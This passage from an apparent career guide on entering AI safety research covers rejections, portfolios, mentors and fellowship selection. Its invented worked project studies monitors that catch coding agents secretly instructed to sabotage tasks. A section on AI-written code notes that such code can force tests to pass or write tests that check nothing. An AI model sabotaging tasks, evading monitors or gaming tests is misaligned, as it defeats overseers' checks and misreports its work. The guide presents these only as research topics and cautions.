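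The average change was tiny, so the researcher was neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the standard deviation is large for ratings that were mostly between 5 and 8. If the changes followed a normal distribution, almost half of these people would have moved by more than one point and about one in seven by more than two, enough to go from the bottom of the usual range to near the top. The two people the researcher now rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". People with low first ratings varied most in how they turned out and tended to rise.

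These numbers are best treated as rough. The researcher reconstructed the first ratings years later, knowing how people had turned out, which probably made the original judgements look better than they were. But some of the change in ratings reflects people improving, not mistakes in the first judgements. All the ratings come from one person, who had met all 60 people, so they don't cover anyone who never got a meeting.

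Employers' methods are imperfect too. 80,000 Hours cites a 2022 reanalysis of about a century of studies, which found correlations with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that a test accounts for, so a work sample accounts for about 11% and an unstructured interview for under 4%. Even seeing someone work for weeks leaves doubt. Beth Barnes, who led the evaluations project that became METR, told Chan that she felt very uncertain after most extended work trials. She cared most about how fast people were growing, which was harder to see than their current skill. Their results also depended heavily on things like how much attention she had given them.

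### What one rejection means, and what five mean

Most rejections are even less informative than a meeting. Chan says first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctorate are expected to spend around ten minutes on each application. Chan also knows of a very qualified candidate whom an organisation rejected because of a clerical error and later hired for the same job. Places are scarce too. *On failing to get EA jobs*, by an applicant rejected mostly in the first round, cites 20 places for 600 applicants at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley.

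Suppose 120 of those 600 would make good researchers, and the centre accepts 12 of them and 8 of the other 480. It is then six times as likely to accept a good applicant as a poor one, which is far better than chance. But 108 of the 580 people it rejects would also have been good. A rejection therefore lowers an applicant's chance of being good only from 20% to about 19%. Five independent rejections from programmes like this would lower it to about 14%.

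The five rejections aren't independent, because all five programmes probably saw much the same application. If that application doesn't mention the applicant's best project, or the applicant has no reference from anyone the reviewers know, every reviewer will notice the same gap. In the extreme case where all five react only to that gap, the last four rejections add nothing and the chance stays at 19%. By a standard formula, *n* ratings that correlate with one another at *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones when averaged. At a correlation of 0.5, five are worth fewer than two. The same applies to advice. 80,000 Hours recommends averaging at least five predictions of your chances, and these are worth more if the people making them have seen different pieces of your work.

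Failing a work test is stronger evidence. If good candidates pass 60% of the time and others 30%, five independent failures would lower the same 20% to under 2%. But five timed coding tests also partly measure the same thing, such as how fast someone thinks, so their results aren't independent. McKenna says he is generally not great at thinking fast, and the researcher Scott Emmons told Chan that he doesn't shine when he has to solve problems on the spot. CHAI turned Emmons down for an internship, but he was a doctoral student there when Chan wrote.

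It therefore helps to record the stage at which each application ended. Five first-round rejections are a reason to have someone in the field read the application, or to add a better piece of work to it. If an applicant fails five different work tests and gets similar criticism each time, they have reason to practise the skill being criticised or try another role.

### Giving up too early and persisting without evidence

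Chan has met people who gave up on AI safety after two programmes turned them down, and others who were too scared to apply anywhere after one bad conversation with a well-known researcher. Common signs of underestimating your fit are ruling yourself out before applying, dismissing what you do well as easy, and comparing yourself with people who have several more years' experience. Barnes once concluded from an unsuccessful internship that she wasn't suited to technical research, though she had spent most of that summer stuck on what turned out to be a simple bug.

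Stories like hers show that people can succeed after failing early, but not how often they do. Chan collected them from people who did well, and those who failed and left the field had no reason to contribute. Chan also warns that the advice to be more ambitious is the opposite of what many people need.

One sign that someone is persisting without evidence is that they keep sending applications with nothing new to put in them. Other signs are that only friends have seen their work, that their applications keep failing at the same stage, or that they decide after each setback that the test didn't count. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes how its writer prioritized applications for about seven months, then decided that this was practice at seeming competent and began offering specific help to existing projects. This is a good change if people on those projects use the help and say what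 was wrong with it, but unpaid work that nobody checks has the same problem as the applications.

The number of rejections is a poor guide to which of the two errors someone is making. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes a job search with 50 rejections that still ended in a role. In the first four months of 2025, the applicant sent 27 applications, took seven work tests and had eight interviews with five organisations. Employers repeatedly showed enough interest to test or interview the applicant, which was a reason to continue. Time alone isn't a good guide either, at least in the first few months. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells people to expect learning and job hunting to take about a year.

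### A stopping rule

Before his first weekend test, Rohan writes down a rule for what would count as failure, because that is easier to decide before failing. He can spare ten hours a week and gives himself 300 hours, or about seven months: 15 hours for a reproduction, 80 for a project, 35 for a course, and 170 for a mentored project and its write-up. He won't count first-round rejections for or against himself.

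At the end he will ask his mentor and two other researchers whether they would be glad to supervise him on a question he had chosen himself. He will send each of the other two a different piece of work, so that their answers don't both depend on the same write-up. If at least two of the three say yes, he will apply for research training. If they don't, but his mentor would hire him to build experiments, he will apply for engineering jobs. If neither happens, or if he has skipped more than a third of his planned hours without a good reason, he will stay in his current job and not reconsider for a year unless someone who knows his work asks him to.

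He needs two yeses because the next step is two or three years of training. Suppose each of the three researchers would say yes to 60% of people who are suited to research and 20% of people who aren't, and that their answers are independent. Requiring two yeses lets through 65% of the suited and 10% of the unsuited, while requiring only one lets through 94% and 49%. One yes would be enough if he were deciding whether to spend another month of evenings on research. He accepts a 35% chance of stopping even if he is suited to research, partly because he would also be happy as an engineer.

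After seven months, one researcher says yes and another sends a friendly reply that doesn't answer the question. Rohan's mentor says his code is excellent and he needs much less help than he did at the start, but she still wouldn't let him choose the experiments. Rohan is tempted to count the friendly reply as a yes, but he keeps to the rule. He drops the university groups from his list and applies to Goodfire as a research engineer, where he could keep learning from the people who choose the questions.

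## Building a portfolio and finding a mentor

Ines, the hypothetical engineer who hopes to work on evaluations or agent monitoring, has no research that employers can read. She needs a portfolio of a few pieces of public work that show she can run an experiment, judge the result, write it up and finish a project. One complete project shows this better than a dozen repositories of course exercises, because someone else chose the questions in those exercises and already knows the answers.

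In survey results that 80,000 Hours published in September 2025, the 38 leaders surveyed emphasized public work. They advised job hunters to show their projects, write posts and comments, and build things that other people can use. Employers need to know that a candidate can do the work and is proactive and reasonable.

The survey also covered non-technical jobs, so some of its advice on courses doesn't apply to technical research. The leaders named BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for European AI policy, then MATS and fellowships at three other organisations. 80,000 Hours doesn't give the number of mentions, so the order may depend on one or two votes. Several leaders thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give someone with one to three years of relevant experience enough AI background to get a job, but they excluded technical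 research roles. Ines can take a course to learn, but the certificate probably won't persuade METR to hire her.

### Skills for a research engineer

A research engineer first needs ordinary Python skills, including version control, the command line and tests. The next step is learning to run and train language models. This means calling a model through a company's programming interface, running a downloadable one on a rented chip, fine-tuning it, and building a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) in PyTorch, the standard research library. ARENA, a set of coding tutorials, covers much of this. The third skill is experiment design, which mostly means choosing comparisons that could prove you wrong. Finding your way around a large codebase comes last, because it is hard to practise without a change you want to make.

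People often neglect to get experience with large codebases. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers. Unlike a notebook of experiments, an accepted contribution to a public library shows that someone can work in a large shared codebase. McKenna's addition to Inspect Evals is a good example.

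Speed matters too. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez write that when Perez describes strong collaborators, he gives 70% of the weight to "getting ideas to work quickly". With coding agents writing the experiments, noticing quickly that an idea isn't working probably matters more than it used to.

Advice on how long to prepare has changed a lot. Someone who followed the most thorough guides of 2022 would study AI risk arguments, Python, machine learning, deep learning and transformers, then reimplement five or more papers before trying an original experiment. At 100 to 200 hours a stage, this takes 600 to 1,200 hours, or one to two years at 12 hours a week. Nanda and Smith wrote that year that people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need, but their guide was still a list of prerequisites, starting with linear algebra.

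By 2025 Nanda was telling people to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it is going well. He reasons that people learn fastest when feedback is quick. They can find out within hours whether their code works, but it takes weeks to learn which experiment to run next and months to learn to have good ideas. A beginner should therefore borrow a question from a paper or a mentor and use it to practise the skills that are quick to learn.

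The newer advice is better for Ines, who already programs for a living, but it suits other people less well. Nanda's month assumes basic Python and some machine learning, and interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because many of its experiments are quick and cheap. Someone starting without Python will need longer, and the old lists are still useful for finding gaps in what they know. The warning sign is finishing one course and signing up for another without running an experiment in between.

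The topics that guides suggest also go out of date. Nanda no longer recommends studying tiny models trained on arithmetic-like tasks, although some of his best-known work did this. He also no longer recommends making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. An old topic is fine for a practice project, but for a portfolio project it helps to ask someone in the field whether anyone still needs the answer.

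### One project in 100 hours

A complete project can be small. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then send a write-up with a summary at the top. Ines allows herself 100 hours because she wants to reproduce a published result first. Her paper and all the numbers below are invented.

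**Choosing the question (8 hours).** AI companies can use one model to monitor another for suspicious behaviour. Ines finds a paper in which a monitor reads a log of what a coding agent did. The researchers had secretly told some agents to sabotage their task. The monitor caught 60% of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest work. The researchers released 200 sabotaged logs and 200 honest ones. Ines asks whether the monitor would catch more if it also read the agent's reasoning. Either answer would help a company decide what to show its monitor, and she can get one without collecting new data. Others have asked similar questions, so she won't present hers as new. She writes down a guess of 70% before starting.

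**Reproducing the result (25 hours).** Her first attempt catches 52%. She runs it twice more and gets almost the same figure, so randomness in the monitor's answers doesn't explain the gap. Eventually she finds that her code cuts off the ends of long logs, where the sabotage often occurs. After fixing this, she gets 58%, which is close enough to continue. If she had still been stuck after 35 hours, she would have tried to reproduce a smaller claim from the same paper.

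**Making one change (12 hours).** She gives the monitor the agent's reasoning and changes nothing else, so it can still flag at most 10 of the 200 honest logs. It now catches 74%.

**Adding baselines (12 hours).** A baseline is a simple method that a more complicated one ought to beat. Ines tries one that ignores the monitor and flags the longest logs. It catches 35% of the sabotage, while guessing would catch about 5%. The sabotaged logs evidently differ from the honest ones in ways unrelated to how suspicious they look, and the monitor may be using some of these differences.

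**Checking for error (20 hours).** The jump from 58% to 74% is bigger than she expected, so she reads 40 randomly chosen sabotaged logs. In nine of them, the agent repeats part of its secret instructions in its reasoning. A monitor could catch these agents just by noticing the wording, which a real saboteur might not repeat. She deletes the repeated instructions from every log and runs the monitor again.

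| What decides which logs to flag | Sabotage caught, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Length of the log | 35% |
| Monitor reading actions | 58% |
| Monitor reading actions and reasoning | 74% |
| The same, with repeated instructions deleted | 64% |

The gain is now six points. Of the 200 logs, the monitor caught 24 only when it could read the reasoning and 12 only when it couldn't. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of 24 + 12, divided by 200, or three points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0 to 12 points, so the reasoning may not help at all.

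**Writing it up (18 hours) and revising it (5 hours).** Ines could summarise the same project in two ways. This is the weak version:

> **Detecting sabotage by AI agents.** I built a monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought to detect sabotage. It catches 74% of attacks, 14 points more than the best published result. This shows that reading an agent's reasoning is essential for AI safety. I will extend the monitor to more models.

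And this is the strong one:

> **Reading an agent's reasoning helped my monitor less than I first thought.** On 200 sabotaged coding tasks, the monitor caught 58% from the agent's actions alone (the original paper reports 60%) and 64% when it also read the reasoning, with a 5% false alarm rate in both cases. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0 to 12 points. I first measured 74% with the reasoning, but some agents had repeated their secret instructions, so I deleted the repeated text. Flagging the longest logs catches 35%, so length may explain part of all these results, including the original paper's. I tested only one monitor model. Here are the code, the prompts and 20 randomly chosen logs.

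The 74% in the weak version is a real measurement, but the summary leaves out everything a reader needs to judge it. An employer would learn from it that Ines can get code to run. The strong version has a duller result, but it shows that she can match a published number, doubt her own best figure and find what was wrong with it. Nanda says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results and poorly of those who oversell. Random examples help because they show that she didn't pick flattering ones.

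Ines spends most of her writing time on the summary, since many readers will stop there. Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application* has useful advice on the rest of the write-up: cutting the jargon, improving the plots, finding the most similar existing work and explaining what is different. Ines then asks two people who haven't followed the project to tell her what she found. If they get it wrong, she rewrites the summary before correcting anything else.

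Projects like this usually go wrong because their scope grows. If Ines had added three more monitor models and a second dataset after seeing 74%, she might have reached 100 hours with a large table and never read the logs.

### What changes when AI agents write the code

Ines could have an agent write nearly all the code for this project. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* recommends this for its 30-hour research sprints, because people have too little time to learn both engineering and research. Participants can use the time they save to choose experiments, interpret surprising results and write. To check that the code does what they intended, they should ask the model to summarize it and keep asking questions until they are confident.

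The argument about time is convincing, but the suggested check is weak. A model can get an experiment wrong and still clearly describe the one it was supposed to write. In slides for a meeting of climate-model software engineers, Rabin (2026) lists typical faults in AI-written code, including two that let wrong code pass its tests: working around a bug to force tests to pass, and writing tests that don't test what they are meant to.

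It is safer for Ines to run checks whose correct results she knows without reading the code. If she randomly shuffles the "sabotaged" and "honest" labels, the monitor should catch about 5% of the logs labeled "sabotaged", the same as its false-alarm rate. A result of 30% would mean the program is leaking the answers somewhere. She can also write ten logs with blatant sabotage, which the monitor should nearly always catch, and calculate one result by hand from the raw output.

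Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that people should use AI only as a tutor when the experience of writing the code is the point, as in ARENA. He was happy for agents to write code that nobody would build on. If an agent had written most of the main experiments, he advised rewriting them by hand before publishing. Agents have improved a lot since then, and a complete rewrite is now hard to justify for most projects. But the part of Ines's code that turns the monitor's scores into percentages might be only 30 lines, and a mistake there would invalidate every result, so she writes it herself. She also needs to practise without AI for any timed coding test that forbids it.

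Agents can produce polished write-ups as easily as code, so ten AI-assisted projects in two months may count against an applicant if none of them contains a decision the applicant can defend. Ines therefore publishes a one-page record of her choices alongside the code, so that an interviewer can ask about any line. The record includes her guess of 70%, the agent's suggestion that she test more models, her reason for reading logs instead, and the mistake about long logs.

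She could also choose a project that mainly shows her judgement. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* argues that as code gets easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying what a program should do and checking that it does it. A well-designed evaluation is likewise a good portfolio piece, because its designer has to decide what counts as success and work out how a model might score well without having the ability being tested.

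### What a good mentor gives

A mentor can save a newcomer months by suggesting a research question. A mentor also knows which papers matter, which comparisons readers will expect and when to give up on a project, which is hard for the person working on it to judge. When Nanda started supervising, he was surprised by how much a weekly conversation helped.

Criticism is most useful while the newcomer can still act on it. A mentor who had seen the 74% on the day Ines got it might have asked within five minutes how the sabotaged logs differed from the honest ones. The same question about a finished draft would have set her back several weeks.

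The mentor can later provide a reference, which employers rely on heavily. A reference is most useful when the employer can judge how strong the praise is. An employer who knows the mentor or the earlier hire learns much more from "She was the second best of the nine people I've supervised, and you hired the best one" than from "She was excellent."

These benefits don't always come from the same mentor. A reference from a well-known researcher helps more with employers, but that researcher may have only 20 minutes a fortnight for mentoring. Someone who entered the field two years ago can often read code and answer messages the same day, though few employers will know how much their praise means. For a first project, a mentor's time matters more than their fame, since a mentor who barely saw the work can't say much about it in a reference.

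Before agreeing to a project, you may want to ask how often you will meet, who decides the next experiment, how quickly the mentor comments on results and what their previous mentees went on to do. If nobody has criticised anything of substance after three weeks, you could ask for criticism of one specific result. If that doesn't work, you could look for a second reader.

Newcomers can also use meetings with a mentor to practise their judgement. Before each meeting, they can write down their questions and the answers they expect, then ask the mentor to explain any answer that differs. This gives them feedback on several decisions a week, while their own experiments might give them feedback on one a month.

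### Part-time projects with a mentor

SPAR is the largest of the part-time programmes. It is remote and doesn't require research experience. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, which typically took mentees 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR usually looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or someone who has been through MATS. Mentors can give between 2 and 10 hours a week. According to Kairos, which runs SPAR, the autumn 2025 round had 309 mentees on 80 projects. With about four mentees to a project, a mentor who gives two hours a week has about half an hour for each.

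The choice of project greatly affects an applicant's odds of acceptance. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular project in one round received 249 applications and the least popular received five. If each project took four people, the first would have accepted under 2% of its applicants and the second 80%.

Applying to more projects also helps, though less than it first appears. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place on at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If each application had an independent chance of success, that chance would be about 9% for the first group (assuming 1.5 applications each) and 5% for the last (assuming eight). The chance per application may be lower for the last group because people choose their best matches first, or write worse answers when they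 write more of them. People who send ten applications may also differ from those who send one. Sending six careful applications, including several to less popular projects, seems sensible, and SPAR advises people to choose projects that match skills they already have.

AI Safety Camp is also online and lasts about three months, but participants join a team under a project lead. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, gives the commitment as 10 hours a week plus weekly meetings. The projects vary widely. In the 2026 edition, one team studied when simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity fail on new data, while another contacted hundreds of people and groups campaigning against harms from AI. Both may be worth doing, but only the classifier project would help Ines get an engineering job. She should look up the project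 lead's own work before applying, because the lead will critique hers.

Apart Research offers mentoring after participants have produced some work. Anyone can enter one of its weekend hackathons, and teams with promising results can move on to its Studio and then its Fellowship. According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, a Studio team first spends about two weeks turning its entry into a proper blog post, then develops a research proposal. Apart Research reports more than 6,000 participants and 22 peer-reviewed papers across 55 events. Few weekend projects lead to a paper, so a hackathon is best treated as a quick way to find collaborators and a research question. The two weeks of rewriting turn a weekend demo into something worth showing to an employer.

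### Meeting people and writing to them

At local groups and conferences, newcomers can make small requests in person. Kairos supports groups at universities, and cities such as London have shared offices where safety researchers work. Outsiders can often visit by emailing whoever runs the office. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey also recommended events, especially in Washington, DC. A specific question, such as "My monitor catches 35% from length alone. Would you trust this dataset?", starts a better conversation than a request for career advice.

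Direct messages work in much the same way. Ines could write this to the senior professor whose name comes last on the monitoring paper:

> Dear Professor, I am passionate about AI safety and have long admired your work. I am a fast learner with a strong software background and am looking for a mentor to help me move into the field. Would you be open to a call about how we might collaborate? I've attached my CV.

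Or she could write this to the first author, a doctoral student:

> Hi, I reproduced the main result in your monitoring paper (58%, against your 60%). In 9 of the 40 sabotaged logs I read, the agent repeats its secret instructions in its reasoning. That doesn't affect your result, but it would inflate results for any monitor that reads the reasoning. **Do you already have a version with these removed?** If not, I can send you mine. I'm a software engineer with four years' experience, and my two-page write-up is here.

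The professor would have to read a CV, guess what Ines wants and consider an open-ended commitment, whereas the student can answer in one line and gets something useful either way. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he will often reply to an email if he can do so within a minute, but has a high bar for anything longer. He recommends putting the important information first and the details behind a link, because the reader may stop at any point. He also wants people to mention their most impressive work plainly, since he has to decide quickly whom to answer. This work doesn't have to be a credential, and he finds a real contribution to an open-source library more interesting than membership of a well-known lab.

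Nanda recommends writing to first authors and people who have recently joined a team. They get fewer messages and have more time, and Nanda thinks they can often mentor a beginner well. When people ask him for mentorship, he tells them to apply to MATS. Compliments now carry less weight because a language model can write an informed-sounding paragraph about anyone's paper. Running an experiment on the recipient's data still takes effort, and the recipient can check the result.

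A first message is too early to ask for mentorship. If the student replies, Ines can ask for 20 minutes of criticism on her next experiment, do what the student suggests and report back. After two or three useful exchanges, she can reasonably propose a call every fortnight for two months. One person not replying means very little, so she writes to five or six people, each about their own work. If none of them replies, she should ask a friend to read the messages and tell her what she seems to be asking for in each one.

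### Working without a mentor

Some people will send good messages and applications and still not find a mentor, because experienced supervisors are scarce. They can do some of a mentor's job themselves. If they extend a recent paper, they can start from a question that someone else has already chosen, and many papers end with a list of experiments that nobody has run. To practise making these choices themselves, newcomers can read a paper's introduction, predict the methods and results, and then compare their predictions with the rest of the paper.

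Deadlines can replace some of the pressure to move on. Nanda suggests trying a different approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering another project after two days. Someone working in the evenings would take most of a week to reach five hours, so it helps to log hours rather than guess how much time has passed.

Newcomers can get criticism from peers. Two or three people at a similar level, from a course or a local group, can meet every week and look for other explanations of each other's latest results. They will miss things that an expert would catch, but they would probably ask why the sabotaged logs are longer. Language models can also help if the request doesn't invite flattery. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he presents a piece of writing as someone else's and asks for harsh criticism, ideally from a different company's model. The model may then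 invent faults, but the newcomer can take some time to check each objection.

A reference is much harder to replace, because peers can't compare a newcomer with people an employer has hired, and a model can't vouch for anyone. The best substitute is work that a knowledgeable stranger has to accept or reject. For example, the maintainers of a shared evaluation library review each contribution, ask for changes and see how the contributor responds. After three or four accepted contributions, a maintainer may be willing to describe that experience to an employer, who can read the public review comments either way. Ines hasn't found a mentor yet, so she turns her cleaned logs into an evaluation and submits it.

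## Choosing fellowships and applying to them

Ines, the hypothetical engineer with a finished monitoring project, still has no mentor, and a full-time fellowship would give her one. Applying to one programme can take from three to forty hours, and some programmes won't suit her, so she should choose which ones to apply to before she starts writing essays.

### What each programme offers

At MATS, people apply to streams, each led by one mentor or team, and each stream picks its own fellows. The *Astra Fellowship* at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, works in a similar way. It offers mentors in empirical research and in strategy and governance, and doesn't require experience in AI safety, but Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* asks for strong familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI and the ability to work on problems that nobody has defined yet.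 Applicants to Pivotal, in London, also choose mentors, and Pivotal says a strong match with one of them can matter more than overall background.

LASR Labs, also in London, accepts people before assigning them projects. Participants spend a week judging possible projects, and LASR then puts them into teams of three or four, which each write a paper with a supervisor. ERA, in Cambridge, likewise gives fellows a mentor only after accepting them, according to its *About the Fellowship*. This suits applicants without a fixed topic, but those who have one risk not getting to work on it. One applicant invited to a final interview at LASR disliked not knowing whether any of the projects would be interesting.

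Anthropic and OpenAI pair fellows with their own researchers. OpenAI gives fellows credits to use its models but no access to internal systems, so they work much like outside researchers (OpenAI, 2026). USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, lists five tracks for the next Anthropic cohort, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems. Applicants who want safety work may want to check what a track involves.

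ARENA, whose exercises many people work through alone, also runs an in-person bootcamp. Participants mostly program in pairs, then spend the last week replicating or extending a paper. The bootcamp suits good programmers who haven't done much machine learning and aren't ready for a research project.

The table gives the latest terms that each programme had advertised by early December 2026. Several programmes don't advertise an acceptance rate.

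| Programme | Length | Pay | Place | Visas | Entry level | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks from 19 January 2027 | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Berkeley or London | J-1 support | Research potential; no machine learning experience needed | 5.7% (summer 2026) |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, next expected January 2027 | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | No sponsorship | Strong Python; no doctorate, papers or machine learning experience needed | – |
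| Astra (Constellation) | 5 months, September 2026 to February 2027 | $8,400 a month | Berkeley, with a London hub for UK-based strategy fellows | J-1 and F-1 support | Relevant technical or other expertise | – |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks from 11 January 2027 | £15,000 in total, plus food and flights | London | Support through a UK exchange scheme | From undergraduates to engineers with ten years' experience | – |
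| Pivotal | 9 weeks, June to August 2026 | £6,000 or £8,000 in total, plus meals, travel and some housing costs | London | Help in some cases | From undergraduates to senior professionals | Typically 3% |
| ERA | 10 weeks from 18 January 2027 | £10,000 in total, plus meals and travel | Cambridge | Support | Anyone aged 18 or over | – (about 20% get an interview) |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 5 months, September 2026 to February 2027 | Monthly stipend, amount not in the announcement | Berkeley or remote | Not in the announcement | Research ability ahead of credentials | – |
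| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, October to November 2026 | None, but covers housing, food and travel | London | Pays visa costs | Good Python and some university maths | – (about 30 places) |

Visa requirements are the first thing to check, because they can rule out a programme. Anthropic's fellows must already have the right to work in the US, UK or Canada and must live there during the programme. Someone without that right can still apply to MATS or Astra, which support the J-1, a US visa for exchange visitors. Astra also takes students on an F-1 visa if their university approves the work. LASR helps people get a UK visa under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme.

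Pay varies more than it appears to in the table, because some programmes quote a total and others a weekly or monthly rate. In London, Anthropic pays fellows £2,310 a week, LASR about £1,150 and Pivotal about £670 at its ordinary rate. MATS pays roughly $1,480 a week, well under half of Anthropic's $3,850, but it covers housing too. Terms also change quickly. MATS offered only $5,000 a month for its ten-week autumn 2026 cohort. Anthropic planned its first cohort, in March 2025, for 10 to 15 people over six months.

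Many fellows stay longer than the advertised length. MATS says more than 80% of those who apply for an extension get one, at $7,680 a month. Pivotal accepted about 90% of extension applications in its last cohort, for up to six months. These rates leave out fellows who didn't apply, so someone whose project is going badly shouldn't assume the same odds.

Most of these programmes are formally open to nearly everyone, so the entry requirements are a poor guide to who gets in.

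### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed evidence on selection comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned web analysis that appears to use the programme's own data on five cohorts of applicants. The writer uses the first person, so the recommendations may be one analyst's opinion and not MATS policy.

Summer 2026 was the first cohort for which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Before that, each stream had reviewed its own. The new process had three stages:

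1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short.
2. Language models scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and the highest scorers went through.
3. Applicants chose particular streams. Each stream reviewed its own applicants, sometimes with a work test or interview, and ranked the ones it wanted.

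MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts:

| Point reached | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 36% |
| At least one stream took the application further | 519 | 24% |
| At least one stream ranked the applicant | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The 63 people who were ranked by a stream but got no offer went on a waiting list. The written description of the process gives the number of people who reached stage 3 as about 600, not 804. The lower number may cover only the empirical track, where 638 people reached that stage.

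Nearly two thirds of applicants left the process before any stream reviewed them, most of them at stage 2. A mentor might have spotted a good project behind one vague line in a CV, but most applications never reached a mentor. Applicants should therefore describe their best work explicitly, including what they did themselves and what they found.

### What relevant experience adds to the score

For empirical applicants, the stage 2 score was:

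score = 0.50 × relevance × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and maths 20%. The relevance multiplier was 1.0 for experience directly related to the applicant's chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

Suppose Ines gets 3 for research skills, 2 for machine learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 3 for maths and 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution score is then 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.8, and her total depends on how relevant her research is:

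| Her experience | Research + technical + soft skills | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | 0.90 + 0.98 + 0.45 | 2.33 |
| Adjacent | 1.28 + 0.98 + 0.45 | 2.71 |
| Direct | 1.50 + 0.98 + 0.45 | 2.93 |

Going from distant to direct experience adds 0.60, or a fifth of her research skills score. She would need nearly six more points in software engineering to gain as much from that alone. Based on averages in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, the typical applicant scores about 1.6 and the typical empirical applicant at stage 3 scores about 2.5, so 0.60 can easily decide whether someone gets through. The same change helps people with weak research skills much less, adding only 0.20 for someone with a 1.

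Ines can raise her multiplier without doing more research by choosing streams close to the project she has finished. Her work on monitoring is direct experience for a stream on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it might be misaligned. For an interpretability stream, the same work might well count as adjacent experience.

MATS also compared the skills that different streams tended to favour at stage 3. Interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to maths and research skills, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. Ines's profile suits control and oversight better, which is another reason to apply to those streams.

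### What predicted selection and later performance

The stage 2 score predicted selection well, but partly because MATS used it to select people. A randomly chosen applicant whom a stream had ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked applicant 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure includes applicants who couldn't be ranked because their scores were too low to reach stage 3. Among those who reached stage 3, it was 68%. Streams almost never ranked anyone from the lowest-scoring tenths of that group.

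MATS used the same coding test, from the testing company CodeSignal, in three earlier cohorts. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, accepted applicants outscored rejected ones 70% to 78% of the time, but the scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, with 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort. The pooled correlation was about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.05.

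The result suggests that a few extra points on the test do little to help MATS predict which of two good applicants will do better research, but coding ability may still matter. Few applicants with very low scores got in, so nobody knows how the others would have done. Fellows who got in despite a poor score probably had other strengths, which would also hide any benefit from coding ability. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS had already switched to a custom version for summer 2026, so old advice on preparing for it may no longer apply.

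Other application data didn't help much either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined test scores, education, experience and, where available, reviewers' scores. These accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The text gives the figure as less than 25%, which fits only the first cohort. These percentages overstate how well the data predicts ratings, because with about 60 fellows and up to nine inputs, noise alone would account for around 15%. The first cohort had fewer inputs, and its 8% is about what noise would produce.

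Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of performance. Each mentor rated fellows on four qualities, such as research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but fellows rated highly on one were usually rated highly on the others. Mentors seem to have formed one overall impression of each fellow. The ratings would also depend on how well the fellow suited the project, which no application could reveal. According to the analysis, selection can identify people who are unlikely to do well, but ranking the best applicants precisely is largely guesswork.

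References from people at AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other type of reference. They also modestly predicted mentors' ratings, but most of that association disappeared after controlling for other parts of the application. People with such references have usually done some safety work already, which probably explains much of their success. Ines could ask for a reference from a maintainer of the evaluation library she submitted work to.

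Repeat applicants also did better, with streams ranking 15.2% of them compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants at stage 3, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%, so repeat applicants were still 1.8 times as likely to be ranked, although their average stage 2 scores were nearly the same as everyone else's. The analysis's conclusion that streams didn't see the two groups very differently by stage 3 understates this gap. Perhaps repeat applicants chose their streams better or had got to know a mentor. Those who came close the first time are also more likely to try again, so reapplying doesn't by itself more than double anyone's chances.

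MATS applicants whose text a detection program flagged as AI-written did somewhat worse, even though MATS had no explicit rule about AI-written text. Applicants are safer writing the essays themselves.

### How long applications take

One applicant to the autumn 2026 MATS cohort spent 35 to 40 hours applying. The first form took two hours, and the tests took four. Essays for individual streams took 20 to 25 hours, and preparing for a single interview took about ten. The applicant wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams and was accepted to one, run by OpenAI's safety team, and rejected from the other eight.

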